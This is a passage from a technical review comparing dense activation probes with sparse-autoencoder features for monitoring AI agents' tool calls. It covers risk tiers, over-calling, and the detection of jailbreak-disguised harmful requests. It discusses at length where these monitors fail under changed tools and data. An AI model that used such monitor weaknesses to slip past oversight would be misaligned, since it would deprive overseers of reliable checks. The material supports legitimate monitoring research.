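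When the store lacks text on a subject, the remedy is to add documents on it. HARP did badly at first on summaries of US Congress bills because the store contained little legal text. Balasubramanian and Feizi added a small set of other legal documents, and performance recovered without any training.

On Gemma 2 9B, HARP found more of the main concepts in a passage than either an SAE or an activation oracle, which is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. When deciding whether an activation contained a given concept, HARP had an AUROC 0.10 higher than the oracle's on the hardest negative examples. Each concept had only two to eight of these examples, so the size of that advantage is uncertain.

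None of these tests involved tool calls. To apply the idea to an agent, a developer could store the activation at every decision point along with the request and the call that followed. After adding a tool called `issue_refund`, they could have the agent retrieve decisions that led to refunds, contrast them with similar requests that didn't, and return a probe within minutes. The log contains the labels for tool identity. For tool need and call error, the agent would have to judge from the saved text whether a call was necessary or correct, and its mistakes would end up in the probe. Risk labels could come from a list of tools grouped by risk tier.

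A new tool has no logged calls, so the agent would have to write requests for it, much as Wu and colleagues wrote two or three per tool. The stored activations are also specific to one model, so the developer would have to compute them all again after a model update. Storing 26 million activations, each made up of 4,096 two-byte numbers, takes about 213 gigabytes. Storing only those from decision points would take much less storage and computation, since an agent that makes 10,000 tool decisions a day would need about seven years to collect 26 million.

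## The case for sparse-autoencoder features

Suppose a developer adds a tool called `rotate_api_key` to an agent. A dense risk probe's training data may not include any calls like it. But an SAE trained on the same model may already have a feature for credentials, because passwords and keys appear in all kinds of text. The developer could add that feature to those that trigger an alarm, and the monitor would cover the new tool without any new labelled calls.

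The general argument for SAEs is that they learn their dictionary of features without labels, so what the features mean doesn't depend on a list of tools. The features represent concepts that recur across tools, such as credentials or amounts of money, so a developer who adds a tool only has to choose among existing features. When the monitor raises an alarm, a person can also see which named features were active, whereas a dense probe has thousands of unnamed weights.

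The documentation of *Kiji Inspector* recommends training the SAE on raw activations rather than on the differences between paired activations, because this preserves a "general feature dictionary". An SAE trained only on the difference between requests for a web search and requests for an internal search would mostly learn what separates those two tools. In Tatsat and Shater's study, the full activation is a better predictor than the SAE features, but they keep the SAE probe because people can inspect it. Goodfire adds that most published comparisons use clean labels and test data close to the training data, which may hide an advantage that SAEs have in messier conditions.

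A developer may not have to train an SAE, because Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists ready-made ones for three generations of Google's Gemma models.

### How Kiji Inspector works

Hapke and Cardozo apply the argument to tool choice in six steps:

1. **Write pairs of requests.** The developer specifies a domain, its tools and the kinds of contrast to study, such as escalating a customer's problem or resolving it. A large language model then writes thousands of pairs that share an intent but need different tools.
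2. **Record activations.** The toolkit puts each request into a prompt with the system prompt and tool descriptions, and runs it through the agent's model. It saves the activation at the token in the output where the model commits to a tool.
3. **Train the SAE.** The toolkit trains a JumpReLU SAE on these activations. Each feature in this kind of SAE has its own learned cut-off. It outputs its value when that is above the cut-off, and zero otherwise.
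4. **Compare the pairs.** The toolkit looks for features that go with particular tool decisions. If one is active for "search the web for the API limits" but not for "search our docs for the API limits", it is a candidate for explaining a web search.
5. **Label the features.** A language model writes a description of each candidate and a report on what drove the decision.
6. **Check the labels.** The toolkit tests whether a description predicts which tokens activate the feature. This is stricter than predicting which texts do, and it can catch a label that fits for the wrong reason.

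The pipeline covers five domains (general tool selection, investment analysis, manufacturing, supply chains and customer support), with 32 tools and 37 types of contrast. *Opening the Black Box*, QCon AI Boston's announcement of a talk by Hapke, reports more than 500,000 pairs. The main model studied is NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano. Once the SAE exists, a developer can pass it an activation from a running agent and, without any labels, get back the most active features with their descriptions.

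### What the developer's claims support

The SAE in this pipeline is trained without labels, but it still depends on a toolset because its training data are activations from prompts that offer those 32 tools. If none of the tools handles credentials, the SAE is unlikely to learn a feature for credentials. Hapke and Cardozo offer ready-made SAEs for three versions of Nemotron and, experimentally, one Gemma model. But they also suggest training a custom SAE to inspect tool choice "in your own agent setup", which seems similar to the retraining that SAEs are meant to avoid.

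They say the five domains show that the approach generalises beyond a single use case. The pipeline does run in all five, but their post reports no test of whether a feature found in one domain works in another. They could test this by choosing features using only the customer-support pairs and measuring how well those features predict tool choice in the supply-chain pairs.

The post doesn't compare the features with a dense probe either. Hapke and Cardozo write that their accompanying paper contains baseline comparisons, but neither the post nor the documentation gives the results. The comparison matters because each of the half a million pairs is labelled with the tool the request needs, so they would also make an excellent training set for a dense probe. The post also mentions cases where an agent picked the right tool for the wrong reason, but doesn't say how many. The documentation describes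 the project as still under heavy development, so these are early claims.

Named features are useful only if the names are right. Dataiku (2026) presents the toolkit as a way for companies in regulated industries to validate what their agents do, and an auditor there would rely on the written descriptions. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that descriptions from Delphi, an automatic labelling tool, failed 38% of the time, some because they were factually wrong and others because they were hard to read. They then built an agent that runs experiments to improve the descriptions, but it did no better than Delphi. Hapke himself warns against treating feature labels as ground truth. A feature labelled "cryptographic keys", for example, might also be active when someone asks a locksmith's assistant about house keys.

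A label can also be accurate without explaining the decision. The credentials feature may be active because the user mentioned a password, while the model chose its tool for some other reason. The token-level check can't detect this because it only compares the label with the text. To find out, a developer has to switch the feature off and see whether the model chooses a different tool. The documentation mentions experiments of this kind but doesn't report their results.

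### A study of unnecessary calls

*To Call or Not to Call* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed results on a narrower question, over-calling, which is calling a tool when the model should have done something else. For example, if a user asks an agent to play music on Spotify but doesn't name a song, the agent should ask which one. On When2Call, a benchmark that includes such requests, six models correctly called a tool on 92 to 99% of the requests that needed one, but handled only 2 to 42% of the others correctly.

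The researchers trained a separate SAE for each model. For Qwen3.5-4B, the SAE converts 2,560 numbers into 20,480 features, with at most 80 active at once. Training began with about 50 million tokens of general web text and continued with about 10 million from When2Call's training data. The reconstruction error jumped when the second stage began, then fell again, so the SAE evidently didn't fit tool prompts well after training on web text alone. The finished SAE had already been trained on many such prompts.

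To find relevant features, Shi and colleagues ran each model on the test requests and had a language model classify the responses. They kept the tool calls and the requests for missing information, discarding direct answers and refusals. The labels therefore record what the model did, not what it should have done. They then ranked every feature by how much its average activation at the last prompt token differed between the two groups, and separately by the AUROC of that activation, and kept the features near the top of both rankings.

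Five or fewer features were typically enough to predict the model's decision almost as well as the full activation, while the same number of random features did little better than chance. The features seem to have been ranked on the same examples later used for cross-validation, which would make the selected features look slightly better than they are. Still, a classifier with five weights should need fewer examples to refit than one with 2,560, so the result is relevant to retraining even though the features don't outperform the full activation.

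Shi and colleagues also used the features to ask why models over-call. They computed a margin m, the average activation of the features that go with calling minus the average of those that go with asking, and fitted

P(call) = sigmoid(βm + β₀)

All six models had a bias toward calling that the features didn't account for. When the features for calling and asking balanced (m = 0), each model was still more likely to call, as shown by a positive β₀, and Qwen3.5-4B had an 89% chance of calling. Steering against this bias raised accuracy on requests that shouldn't lead to a call by 4 to 17 points on five models, and raised overall accuracy on four.

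### The same features on a second benchmark

The study's best evidence on reuse comes from ACEBench, another tool-calling benchmark. Shi and colleagues took 50 requests that need a function call and 50 that lack necessary information. They kept each SAE and its selected features (up to 25 for each side) unchanged but refitted β and β₀.

Both Gemma models called a tool on virtually every request, so there were too few examples of asking for a fit. For the other four models, calls were still more frequent at higher margins, and β₀ was still positive. The table gives the fitted probability of a call at m = 0 on each benchmark, with 95% intervals for the second benchmark.

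| Model | When2Call | ACEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89% | 76% (65 to 84%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 99.0% (97.8 to 99.7%) |
| Ministral-3-3B | 93% | 74% (64 to 83%) |
| Ministral-3-8B | 84% | 64% (53 to 75%) |

On three of the four models, the old β₀ lies outside the new interval. A developer who kept it would overestimate how likely those models are to call a tool when the features balance. Some of the change may come from the mix of requests, since a lower share of calls tends to lower β₀. Qwen3.5-4B called a tool on 82% of the When2Call examples in the fit and 72% of the ACEBench ones. Whatever the cause, the features remained informative, but the classifier's constant needed adjusting.

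It is harder to say how informative the old features remained on ACEBench, because the researchers don't report an AUROC for them there. They also don't compare results tool by tool. In two examples that they traced back to the input, most of the features' activation came from the tool definitions and the user's request, so rewriting a tool's definition could also change the features' values.

Without refitting, the steering raised average accuracy on the four models from 78.0% to 83.75%, using directions and strength fixed on When2Call. But a steering vector made from average activations, without an SAE, reached 82.75%, or four fewer correct responses out of 400. Shi and colleagues had tuned that vector's strength separately for each model, also on When2Call. Directions from a dense method can evidently also transfer between these benchmarks.

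In a smaller test, Shi and colleagues let Qwen3.5-4B reason in writing before it acted. Its accuracy on requests that lacked information rose from 36% to 59%, but the margin at which it was equally likely to call a tool or ask for the missing information barely moved, from −0.53 to −0.57, which is within the statistical uncertainty. The old decision boundary would probably have kept working here, though the test did not change the tools or requests.

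### What the cut-off adds

An SAE encoder computes each feature the way a linear probe does, by multiplying the activation by one row of weights and adding a constant, and then applies a cut-off that sets most features to zero. The dictionary for Qwen3.5-4B is therefore equivalent to 20,480 linear probes trained without labels, followed by the cut-off. An SAE could have an advantage when prompts or tools change because its directions are better or because the cut-off removes unwanted changes.

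The earlier two-number example separates these possibilities. Call its first number, which tracks the need for a tool, s. It is 1.5 for the request that needs one and 0.5 for the other, while the second number tracks only wording. Now add an SAE feature that reads only s:

z = max(0, s − 1)

Each cell in the table gives the score for the request that needs a tool, followed by the score for the one that doesn't. A positive score raises a flag.

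| Change | Dense probe, w = (2, 1) | Dense probe, w = (2, 0) | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 0.5, 0 |
| Second number rises by 2 | 3, 1 | 1, −1 | 0.5, 0 |
| s rises by 0.4 | 1.8, −0.2 | 1.8, −0.2 | 0.9, 0 |
| s rises by 0.8 | 2.6, 0.6 | 2.6, 0.6 | 1.3, 0.3 |
| s falls by 0.6 | −0.2, −2.2 | −0.2, −2.2 | 0, 0 |

When the second number rises, the original dense probe flags both requests and the SAE feature is unaffected. But the dense probe that reads only s is also unaffected, so the improvement comes from the direction rather than sparsity. When s rises by 0.4, the cut-off keeps the SAE feature's score at zero for the request that doesn't need a tool. The dense probes' scores change, but their decisions are still right. When s rises by 0.8, all three wrongly flag that request.

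The last row shows a drawback of the cut-off. When s falls by 0.6, both dense probes and the SAE feature miss the request that needs a tool. A developer can fix either dense probe by lowering its threshold, because the two requests still have different scores. The SAE feature outputs zero for both requests, so no threshold can separate them.

Zeroing is more useful when a classifier adds up many features. Suppose it adds 20 numbers like s, each at 0.5 for a harmless request, and a new system prompt raises each by 0.1. The plain sum rises by 2, twice the gap in s between the two requests in the example. With a cut-off at 1, all 20 features stay at zero and the sum doesn't change. In theory, then, an SAE probe has the clearest advantage over a dense one when a small drift is spread over many features.

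That advantage is less certain for the SAEs in the over-calling study, which keep the largest values instead of applying fixed cut-offs. An SAE that could keep only one of the two numbers in the example would keep the first for the activation (1.5, 0). If the second number rose by 2, the SAE would keep the second and set the first to zero, even though s hadn't changed. A longer tool list might similarly activate enough other features that the SAE drops the one a monitor needs.

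An SAE's directions could be better than a probe's, because the SAE learns from far more varied text than one agent's examples. But a developer still needs labels to choose among the features. In the earlier example with misleading `delete_` names, a feature for the word "delete" would rank near the top, and a classifier built on it would make the same mistakes as the dense probe. The developer can at least read the feature's description and reject it before deploying the monitor.

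### Reusing the dictionary and reusing the classifier

People who say that SAE features transfer often conflate two claims. The first is that the dictionary's features are still active for the same ideas when the tools change. The second is that a classifier built on those features still works with the same weights and threshold, which can be false even when the first claim is true.

Suppose the agent with `rotate_api_key` has a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the credentials feature is active. This works well because no other tool involves credentials. The developer then adds `search_help_pages`, and users start asking how to reset their passwords. The credentials feature is correctly active for those questions, but looking up a help page is harmless. The dictionary still works, but the classifier now produces false alarms. To fix it, someone has to supply examples of harmless requests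 about passwords and fit new weights, just as they would for a dense probe.

A new tool can also make a different feature relevant. If the developer adds `transfer_funds`, the dictionary may well have a feature for payments, but the old classifier gives it no weight. Someone has to notice the omission, choose the feature and decide how active it must be to trigger an alarm.

Hapke and Cardozo offer a reusable dictionary but don't report testing a classifier on new tools. On ACEBench, Shi and colleagues reused the dictionary and the selected features but refitted the last two parameters. Neither project shows that a complete SAE probe works on a new agent without adjustment.

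Reusing the dictionary saves some computing, but computing was never the main burden. Shi and colleagues needed about four GPU-hours to train each SAE. The company with five agents on each of two models would need two dictionaries, however many tools it added. Training them would take about eight GPU-hours if its models were similar in size to those Shi and colleagues used. The company would still have to label examples for any classifier that didn't carry over. An SAE would reduce that work only if a few features were enough for the classification and the company already knew which ones.

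Choosing features from scratch takes more than a few examples, because some features in a large dictionary can match the label by chance. With five positive and five negative examples, a feature unrelated to the label has a 1 in 252 chance of ranking all the positives first. Among 20,480 such features, about 81 would do so. With ten examples of each kind, the chance falls to 1 in 184,756, and the expected number of features to about 0.1. Real features are zero on most inputs, so fewer of them would produce perfect rankings by chance. But a developer who picks features for a new tool from two or three requests, the number Wu and colleagues used for their averages, could easily choose a feature unrelated to the tool.

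## Dense probes and sparse features compared under changed data

Tatsat and Shater ran the most direct test of whether SAE features help a tool probe carry over to new data. They trained a dense probe and an SAE probe on NVIDIA's records of multi-step tasks, then applied both to BFCL without refitting them or changing their thresholds. The dense probe did better in three of the four comparisons. Dense probes also did better in most experiments on other subjects, although Goodfire found the opposite when it moved from synthetic to real data.

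### How the two probes are built

Both kinds of probe start from activations averaged over the last 32 tokens before each decision, at six layers of GPT-OSS-20B and four layers of Gemma 3 27B. The dense probe uses these averages directly. The SAE probe passes each layer's average through an existing public SAE, joins the features from all the layers and keeps the ones that best separate the classes. The SAE probe for tool need uses 200 features on GPT-OSS and 2,000 on Gemma, and the SAE probes for risk use 1,000 each.

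Averaging before encoding may put the SAE probe at a disadvantage, because developers normally train SAEs on the activations of single tokens, and an average over 32 tokens is a different kind of input. For the earlier feature z = max(0, s − 1), if s is 3 on one token and 0 on the other 31, encoding each token separately gives a feature value of 2 on that one token. Averaging first reduces s to about 0.09, which is below the cut-off of 1, so the feature is zero. The dense probe loses less, because 0.09 is still different from 0 and training can give it a larger weight. Tatsat and Shater chose the average to stabilise the signal and limit computation, and they don't report a version that encodes each token first.

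The tool-need labels come from the reference solutions in both datasets, so they mean much the same thing. The risk labels are less comparable, because Tatsat and Shater designed their keyword tiers for NVIDIA's tools and had to map BFCL's tools onto those tiers with another set of rules.

### The results

The table gives the share of steps on which each probe matched the reference label, with the dense probe first.

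| Target | Model | Held-out NVIDIA steps (dense / SAE) | BFCL (dense / SAE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool need | Gemma 3 27B | 81.0 / 71.4% | 81.9 / 77.7% |
| Tool need | GPT-OSS-20B | 81.8 / 75.3% | 84.7 / 87.6% |
| Tool risk | Gemma 3 27B | 96.3 / 88.5% | 52.9 / 43.7% |
| Tool risk | GPT-OSS-20B | 94.0 / 90.3% | 52.2 / 46.6% |

On the held-out steps, the dense probe scores 4 to 10 percentage points higher than the SAE probe. For GPT-OSS, the dense probe's test set contains 83 high-risk steps and the SAE probe's contains 69, so the two can't have been scored on exactly the same steps. But the 6.5-point gap in tool need, with over 1,900 steps for each probe, is too large to be due to chance.

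The dense risk probe also raises fewer false alarms. On GPT-OSS, it caught 64 of 83 high-risk steps (77%) and wrongly flagged 8 other steps as high-risk. The SAE probe caught 71% and wrongly flagged 20.

On BFCL, where both probes were tested on the same steps, the SAE probe beat the dense probe only on tool need with GPT-OSS. It also narrowed the gap on tool need with Gemma, from 9.6 points to 4.2, but fell further behind on risk with both models. On tool need with GPT-OSS, the SAE probe scored 12.3 points higher than it had on the kind of data it was trained on, while the dense probe gained only 2.9. Taken alone, the tool-need results could be read as evidence that SAE features hold up better when the tools change, but it is odd that either probe did better on unfamiliar data.

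### Why agreement on BFCL is hard to interpret

The likely explanation is that far more of the BFCL steps need a tool. Tatsat and Shater don't give the share directly, but it follows from how the models behaved. GPT-OSS failed to call a tool on 10.8% of the steps that needed one, made an unnecessary call on 56.3% of the others, and was right on 83.6% overall. If s is the share of steps that need a tool,

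0.892s + 0.437(1 − s) = 0.836

so s is about 0.88. Gemma's figures give the same answer. In the held-out NVIDIA data, the share is about 52%.

A rule that always predicts "tool" uses no information from the model, yet it would therefore match the reference on about 88% of the BFCL steps. None of the four tool-need probes beats this rule. The best of them, the SAE probe, scores 87.6%.

The probes may still have learned something, since a probe can rank the steps well and lose to the constant rule because its threshold is wrong for the new mix. But probes that make quite different errors could reach the winning score of 87.6%. On the held-out steps, the SAE probe for GPT-OSS caught 74% of those that needed a tool and correctly cleared 77% of the rest. With the same rates on BFCL, it would have scored about 74%, so to reach 87.6% it must have caught at least 86% of the tool steps. Perhaps those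 steps are easier to recognise in BFCL. Or perhaps the probe's outputs rose on all steps, in which case it would also raise more false alarms. Catching 95% of the tool steps and clearing only 35% of the others would also give 87.6%.

An AUROC for each probe on BFCL would distinguish these possibilities, but Tatsat and Shater report only agreement. They conclude that thresholds need recalibrating for a new set of tools. Because they evaluated only a limited slice of BFCL, they do not generalise from the differences between the probes. If that slice had 500 steps, the SAE probe's lead of 2.9 points would be 14 or 15 steps.

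Tatsat and Shater also fitted new probes for each model, so their experiment tests changes of data and tools but not of model.

On held-out tasks in the NVIDIA data, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool on 343 steps that needed one. The SAE tool-need probe flagged about 258 of these, or 75%, almost the same as its 74% on tool steps in general. If it only predicted the model's next move, it should have done much worse on these steps, so it seems to track whether a tool is needed, at least as the reference solutions define it. There is no matching figure for the dense probe.

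### A trading episode

Risk agreement fell to around half on BFCL for both kinds of probe. The cause could be the probes, the rules that assign the new tools to tiers, or both. Tatsat and Shater publish the SAE probe's outputs on GPT-OSS for one BFCL conversation about trading shares, which show what such failures can look like.

| Expected call | Probability of low risk | Probability of high risk | Reference tier |
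|---|---|---|---|
| `place_order` | 0.014 | 0.984 | High |
| `get_order_details` | 0.327 | 0.668 | Low |
| `cancel_order` | 0.175 | 0.812 | Medium |
| `get_account_info` | 0.160 | 0.837 | Low |
| `create_ticket` | 0.017 | 0.983 | Medium |

The risk probe classified all five steps as high-risk, but only the first is high-risk according to the reference. Two of the four misclassified steps are plain lookups. The tool-need probe was correct on all five steps. Each needed a tool, and the probe assigned probabilities between 0.77 and 0.997.

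Recalibration would fix some of these errors. If the monitor called a step high-risk only when the probability of high risk exceeded 0.9, and otherwise chose the likelier of the other two tiers, it would classify both lookups correctly and get three of the five steps right. It would still flag `create_ticket`, whose high-risk probability of 0.983 is almost identical to that of placing an order. No practical threshold separates those two, so the developer would have to refit the probe. The medium tier never gets a probability above 0.013, so `cancel_order` would move from high to low, which is also wrong.

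Finance as a topic doesn't seem to be the problem. In a conversation from the NVIDIA data, the same probe gave requests for company balance sheets a 99% probability of being low-risk. But that user was only looking things up, whereas the trading conversation begins with an order. Because the probe's input is an average over recent text, it may be responding to the earlier conversation instead of the next call. That is a guess, and the reference tiers are also debatable, since cancelling an order can cost as much money as placing one. Tatsat and Shater don't show the dense probe's outputs for this episode, so we can't use it to judge which of the two works better.

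### What inspection shows

Tatsat and Shater keep the SAE probe for inspection rather than accuracy, but their lists of the strongest features are mixed evidence of how much inspection helps.

For tool need on GPT-OSS, the labels of the top five features concern mathematical expressions, numbers, legal language, numerical sequences, and coordinates or measurements. Numbers are a sensible sign that an agent needs a calculator, but they would be little help in recognising that it should look up a song. For risk on Gemma, all five labels concern passwords, accounts and logging in. These suit the NVIDIA data, where logging in counts as high-risk, but do not cover transferring money or deleting files. A developer who read these lists before deployment could have predicted that the probes might struggle with new tools, which is an advantage over a dense probe. The GPT-OSS risk features are harder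 to use in this way; for example, one of the top five has a label about motivation and overcoming challenges.

On ten held-out steps, setting the ten strongest tool-need features to zero reversed four of the GPT-OSS probe's decisions. On Gemma, setting 200 features to zero reversed only one of ten, so someone auditing that probe would have to consider hundreds of features to explain a typical warning.

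Even a feature with a clear label can mislead. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for SAE features associated with mistakes by GPT-2 small, a very small language model, on a sentence-completion task. The feature with the strongest association was labelled "cryptographic keys". It was responding to the words "the keys" in some of the sentences, and the model got 93% of those sentences wrong. Removing the feature's contribution from the activations didn't improve the model's answers. When the researchers regenerated the sentences with five random seeds, the feature ranked first for only one of them. The 100 best SAE features together predicted the mistakes no better than a probe on the full activation, with an AUROC of 0.927 compared with 0.929 for the probe.

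### Eight changed test sets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) is the broadest comparison of the two kinds of probe, though it does not involve tools. It covers 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. Their SAE probes read the last token of each text and use the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differ most between the two classes.

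They asked whether adding SAE probes would help someone who already had good alternatives. For each task, they chose the dense method with the best validation score, then repeated the choice with SAE probes included. With plenty of training data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one class rare, or mislabeling up to half the examples. The procedure picked SAE probes more often under these conditions, for up to 40 tasks, but the average test score still didn't improve meaningfully.

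For changes in the data, they built or borrowed eight new test sets and scored the probes on 300 examples from each:

- Two contained more extreme versions of the original examples, for judging grammar and logical entailment.
- Three translated the texts into another language.
- Three altered the way names were written, or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters.

Here the researchers compared one dense logistic regression with one SAE probe, because validation data from the original tasks can't be used to pick the best method for a changed test set. The dense probe generally performed better.

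The researchers traced one of the failures to a single feature. The task was to detect the phrase "living room" in text. The SAE's feature for mentions of living rooms scored an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on the French version. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. Its label was accurate for English, but the feature had captured an English expression rather than the idea of a living room. A feature for deleting things could similarly be active for a tool called `delete_file` but inactive for `purge_records`.

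The researchers also checked whether the SAE probes were relying on misleading features. They took the eight strongest features for a task, had OpenAI's o1 model rank them by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, and dropped the least relevant. On two tasks, keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on changed data by 0.024 and 0.052. The probes had lost much more than that through the change, so most of the loss came from relevant features that didn't carry over rather than from misleading ones.

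### How weak baselines flatter sparse features

An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues show that such an advantage can come from letting SAE probes use more of the text than dense probes. The Anthropic study took each feature's highest value over all the tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their tasks, SAE probes won on 19.6% of tasks against dense probes that read only the last token, compared with 2.2% when both kinds read only the last token.

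Most of the increase came from reading more of the text. When the researchers gave the dense side an attention probe, which can also use the whole text because it learns how much weight to put on each token, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the same researchers describe this as a recurring pattern in which promising SAE results disappeared once they found a strong alternative. Tatsat and Shater at least avoid giving one probe more of the text than the other, because both of their probes receive the same 32-token averages.

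Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight types of SAE published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer types were slightly better for probing, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

Sparse features did show one strength, on a well-known set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE feature often disagreed with the labels, and the labels were often wrong. The feature was more accurate than the dense probe on the mislabelled sentences, although the two were about equally accurate over the whole set. This could matter for tools, since developers often get their labels from keywords or from another language model. But it requires a feature that already matches the target, and no one has shown that such a feature exists for detecting when a tool is needed or a call is wrong.

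*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) tests dense, SAE and attention probes trained to recognise spam from one to ten spam emails. Adding 1,750 ordinary emails, instead of keeping the classes equal, raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on average. On text messages, the gain was only 0.012, and at a 1% false-alarm rate the probes caught slightly less spam than with equal classes. These results are averaged over the different kinds of probe, so they don't show whether SAE probes do better than dense ones when positive examples are rare. They do suggest that a large log of harmless tool calls would help a developer who has few dangerous examples, but would help less once the data change.

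### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

*Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, March 2025) reports how SAEs performed on a task where Google DeepMind's interpretability team expected them to do well. The task was to detect harmful user requests, even when disguised by a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's safety training. The team reasoned that a probe with only a few features should cope better with new kinds of request than one with thousands of weights, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

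The comparison used Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 from other datasets for testing. The test prompts included two jailbreaks that were absent from training, as well as harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to put a dangerous-sounding text into capital letters.

The dense probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on these unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data well. An SAE probe with around 20 features did nearly perfectly on new prompts of the familiar kind but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The SAE probes could hardly have beaten a dense score this close to 1, but they also failed to match it.

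Part of the explanation is that the SAE discards information. The team trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of on the activation itself. This lowered the score by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 with the further-trained SAE. A developer who compared the two probes only on held-out examples from the same agent would have missed the difference.

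The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the training data. One of the strongest features was for question marks, which led the team to realise that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes, so the dense probe's excellent score depends partly on what they learned from the SAE. A developer could likewise use SAE features to look for misleading patterns in tool-use training data, fix the data, and then deploy a dense probe. An SAE may not be essential, though, because Kantamneni and colleagues found similar patterns by checking which ordinary texts a dense probe scored highest.

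### From synthetic to real messages

The main result in favour of SAE probes is in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents. For privacy reasons, Goodfire couldn't train on real messages, so it trained every probe on messages written by a language model and tested it on real ones.

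Each probe classifies every token of a message using activations from Llama-3.1-8B. Goodfire trained the SAE, which has 32,768 features, on English and Japanese text. On real messages, the SAE probe detected considerably more of the personal information than the dense probe did. It also outperformed attention probes, which Goodfire had tuned extensively. Rakuten deployed the SAE probe.

Goodfire's probes aren't linear, however. Goodfire tried logistic regression but got better results from methods that combine many decision trees, a random forest for the SAE features and XGBoost for the raw activations. A decision tree usually splits the data on one number at a time. This suits SAE features, which may each represent a concept, better than raw activations, in which a concept is normally spread over many numbers. XGBoost was still the best method Goodfire found for raw activations, so this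 doesn't invalidate the result. But the classifiers differed as well as the inputs, so the gap can't be attributed to the SAE features alone.

Goodfire also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, on the same synthetic data. It matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of each piece of personal information, and did better when a partial match was enough. Goodfire argues for the SAE probe because developers can add new probes to a model they are already running with little extra compute, and can inspect the features. Adding dense probes also takes little extra compute.

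### Why Goodfire's result differs

Goodfire was surprised by its own result and suggests several explanations. Some of them apply to tool probes better than others.

The most evidence is for changes in language. On data like the training data, Goodfire's SAE probes did better than dense probes in Japanese and in mixed-language settings, but not in English alone. Goodfire's SAE was trained on text that included Japanese, whereas the living-room feature in Kantamneni and colleagues' study failed on French. So an SAE may help with an unfamiliar language if its training covered that language. This gives no particular reason to expect an advantage for an agent whose prompts and tools are all in English.

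Goodfire also classified each token, while Kantamneni, Smith and their colleagues classified whole texts. A tool-need probe gives one answer per decision, so in this respect it is more like the studies in which dense probes did better. Whether a token belongs to a phone number depends mostly on the words around it, and a phone-number feature may be close to what is needed. An agent's need for a tool depends on the request, the tool list and what the model can do by itself.

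The change from synthetic to real messages may simply have been larger than the changes in other studies. Goodfire's real messages varied more in format and length, and contained a different mix of personal information. If SAEs help mainly when the change is large, they might help a developer who trains on invented tool calls and deploys on real ones. But nobody has measured the size of these changes on a common scale. The SAE probe also mostly did worse than the dense probe when moving from NVIDIA's data to BFCL, even though that move changes the tools, the format and the share of steps that need a tool.

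Finally, Goodfire's SAE has eight times as many features as the activation has dimensions, compared with about 32 times in most earlier work. Goodfire suspects that larger SAEs split a concept into narrow features, so a probe with few training examples learns some of them and misses the rest. Goodfire could test this by repeating the experiment with SAEs of several sizes.

### Bad concepts or bad dictionaries

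Smith and colleagues were not sure what caused their negative result. "Harmful intent" may be too vague to correspond to a few features in any SAE, or the model may represent it through a few clear concepts that current SAEs fail to learn.

Artificial data can separate these possibilities. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates activations from known features, so the concepts certainly exist. Linear probes trained with labels detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. Vague concepts can't explain that gap, so at least some of the problem lies in the SAEs. The test and training data came from the same source, though, so these results aren't evidence about transfer.

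A new tool often combines familiar ideas in a new way, and Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that both kinds of probe are badly suited to this. Models appear to represent more concepts than an activation has numbers, so the directions for different concepts have to overlap. A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and three concepts each add something to it:

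- credentials add (1, 0)
- deletion adds (0, 1)
- a read-only lookup adds (−1, −1)

A developer wants a linear probe to detect credentials. The training data contain a tool that deletes credentials, with activation (1, 1), and a tool that looks up deleted files, with activation (−1, 0). The boundary lies halfway between them, and the probe's logit for an activation (x, y) is 2x + y − 0.5, which is 2.5 for the first tool and −2.5 for the second. The developer then adds a tool that looks up credentials, with activation (0, −1). Its logit is −1.5, so the probe misses it, although credentials and lookups both appeared in the training data.

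Refitting on all three tools would solve the problem. For example, the logit 2x − y gives 1, −2 and 1. But a method given the three directions wouldn't need new labels. It could detect credentials in (0, −1), because credentials and a lookup are the only two concepts that produce that point when added in positive amounts.

SAEs are supposed to recover individual concepts, but Barin-Pacela and colleagues find that they do this poorly when concepts appear in new combinations. On artificial data, replacing the SAE's encoder with a slower method that searches for the best combination of features for each input didn't close the gap. The same method recovered the concepts almost perfectly when it was given the true directions. They conclude that the problem lies in the SAEs' dictionaries, where many of the directions are substantially wrong.

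On real activations, their per-input search with a separately learned dictionary did better than a dense probe on Pythia-70M, a tiny language model. On Gemma 2 2B, it beat one common type of SAE on all eight datasets tested. This is the most promising recent evidence for the idea behind SAEs, but it comes from small models and tasks without tools. It also supports a different method from the SAE probes available to developers today.

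### Choosing features by hand

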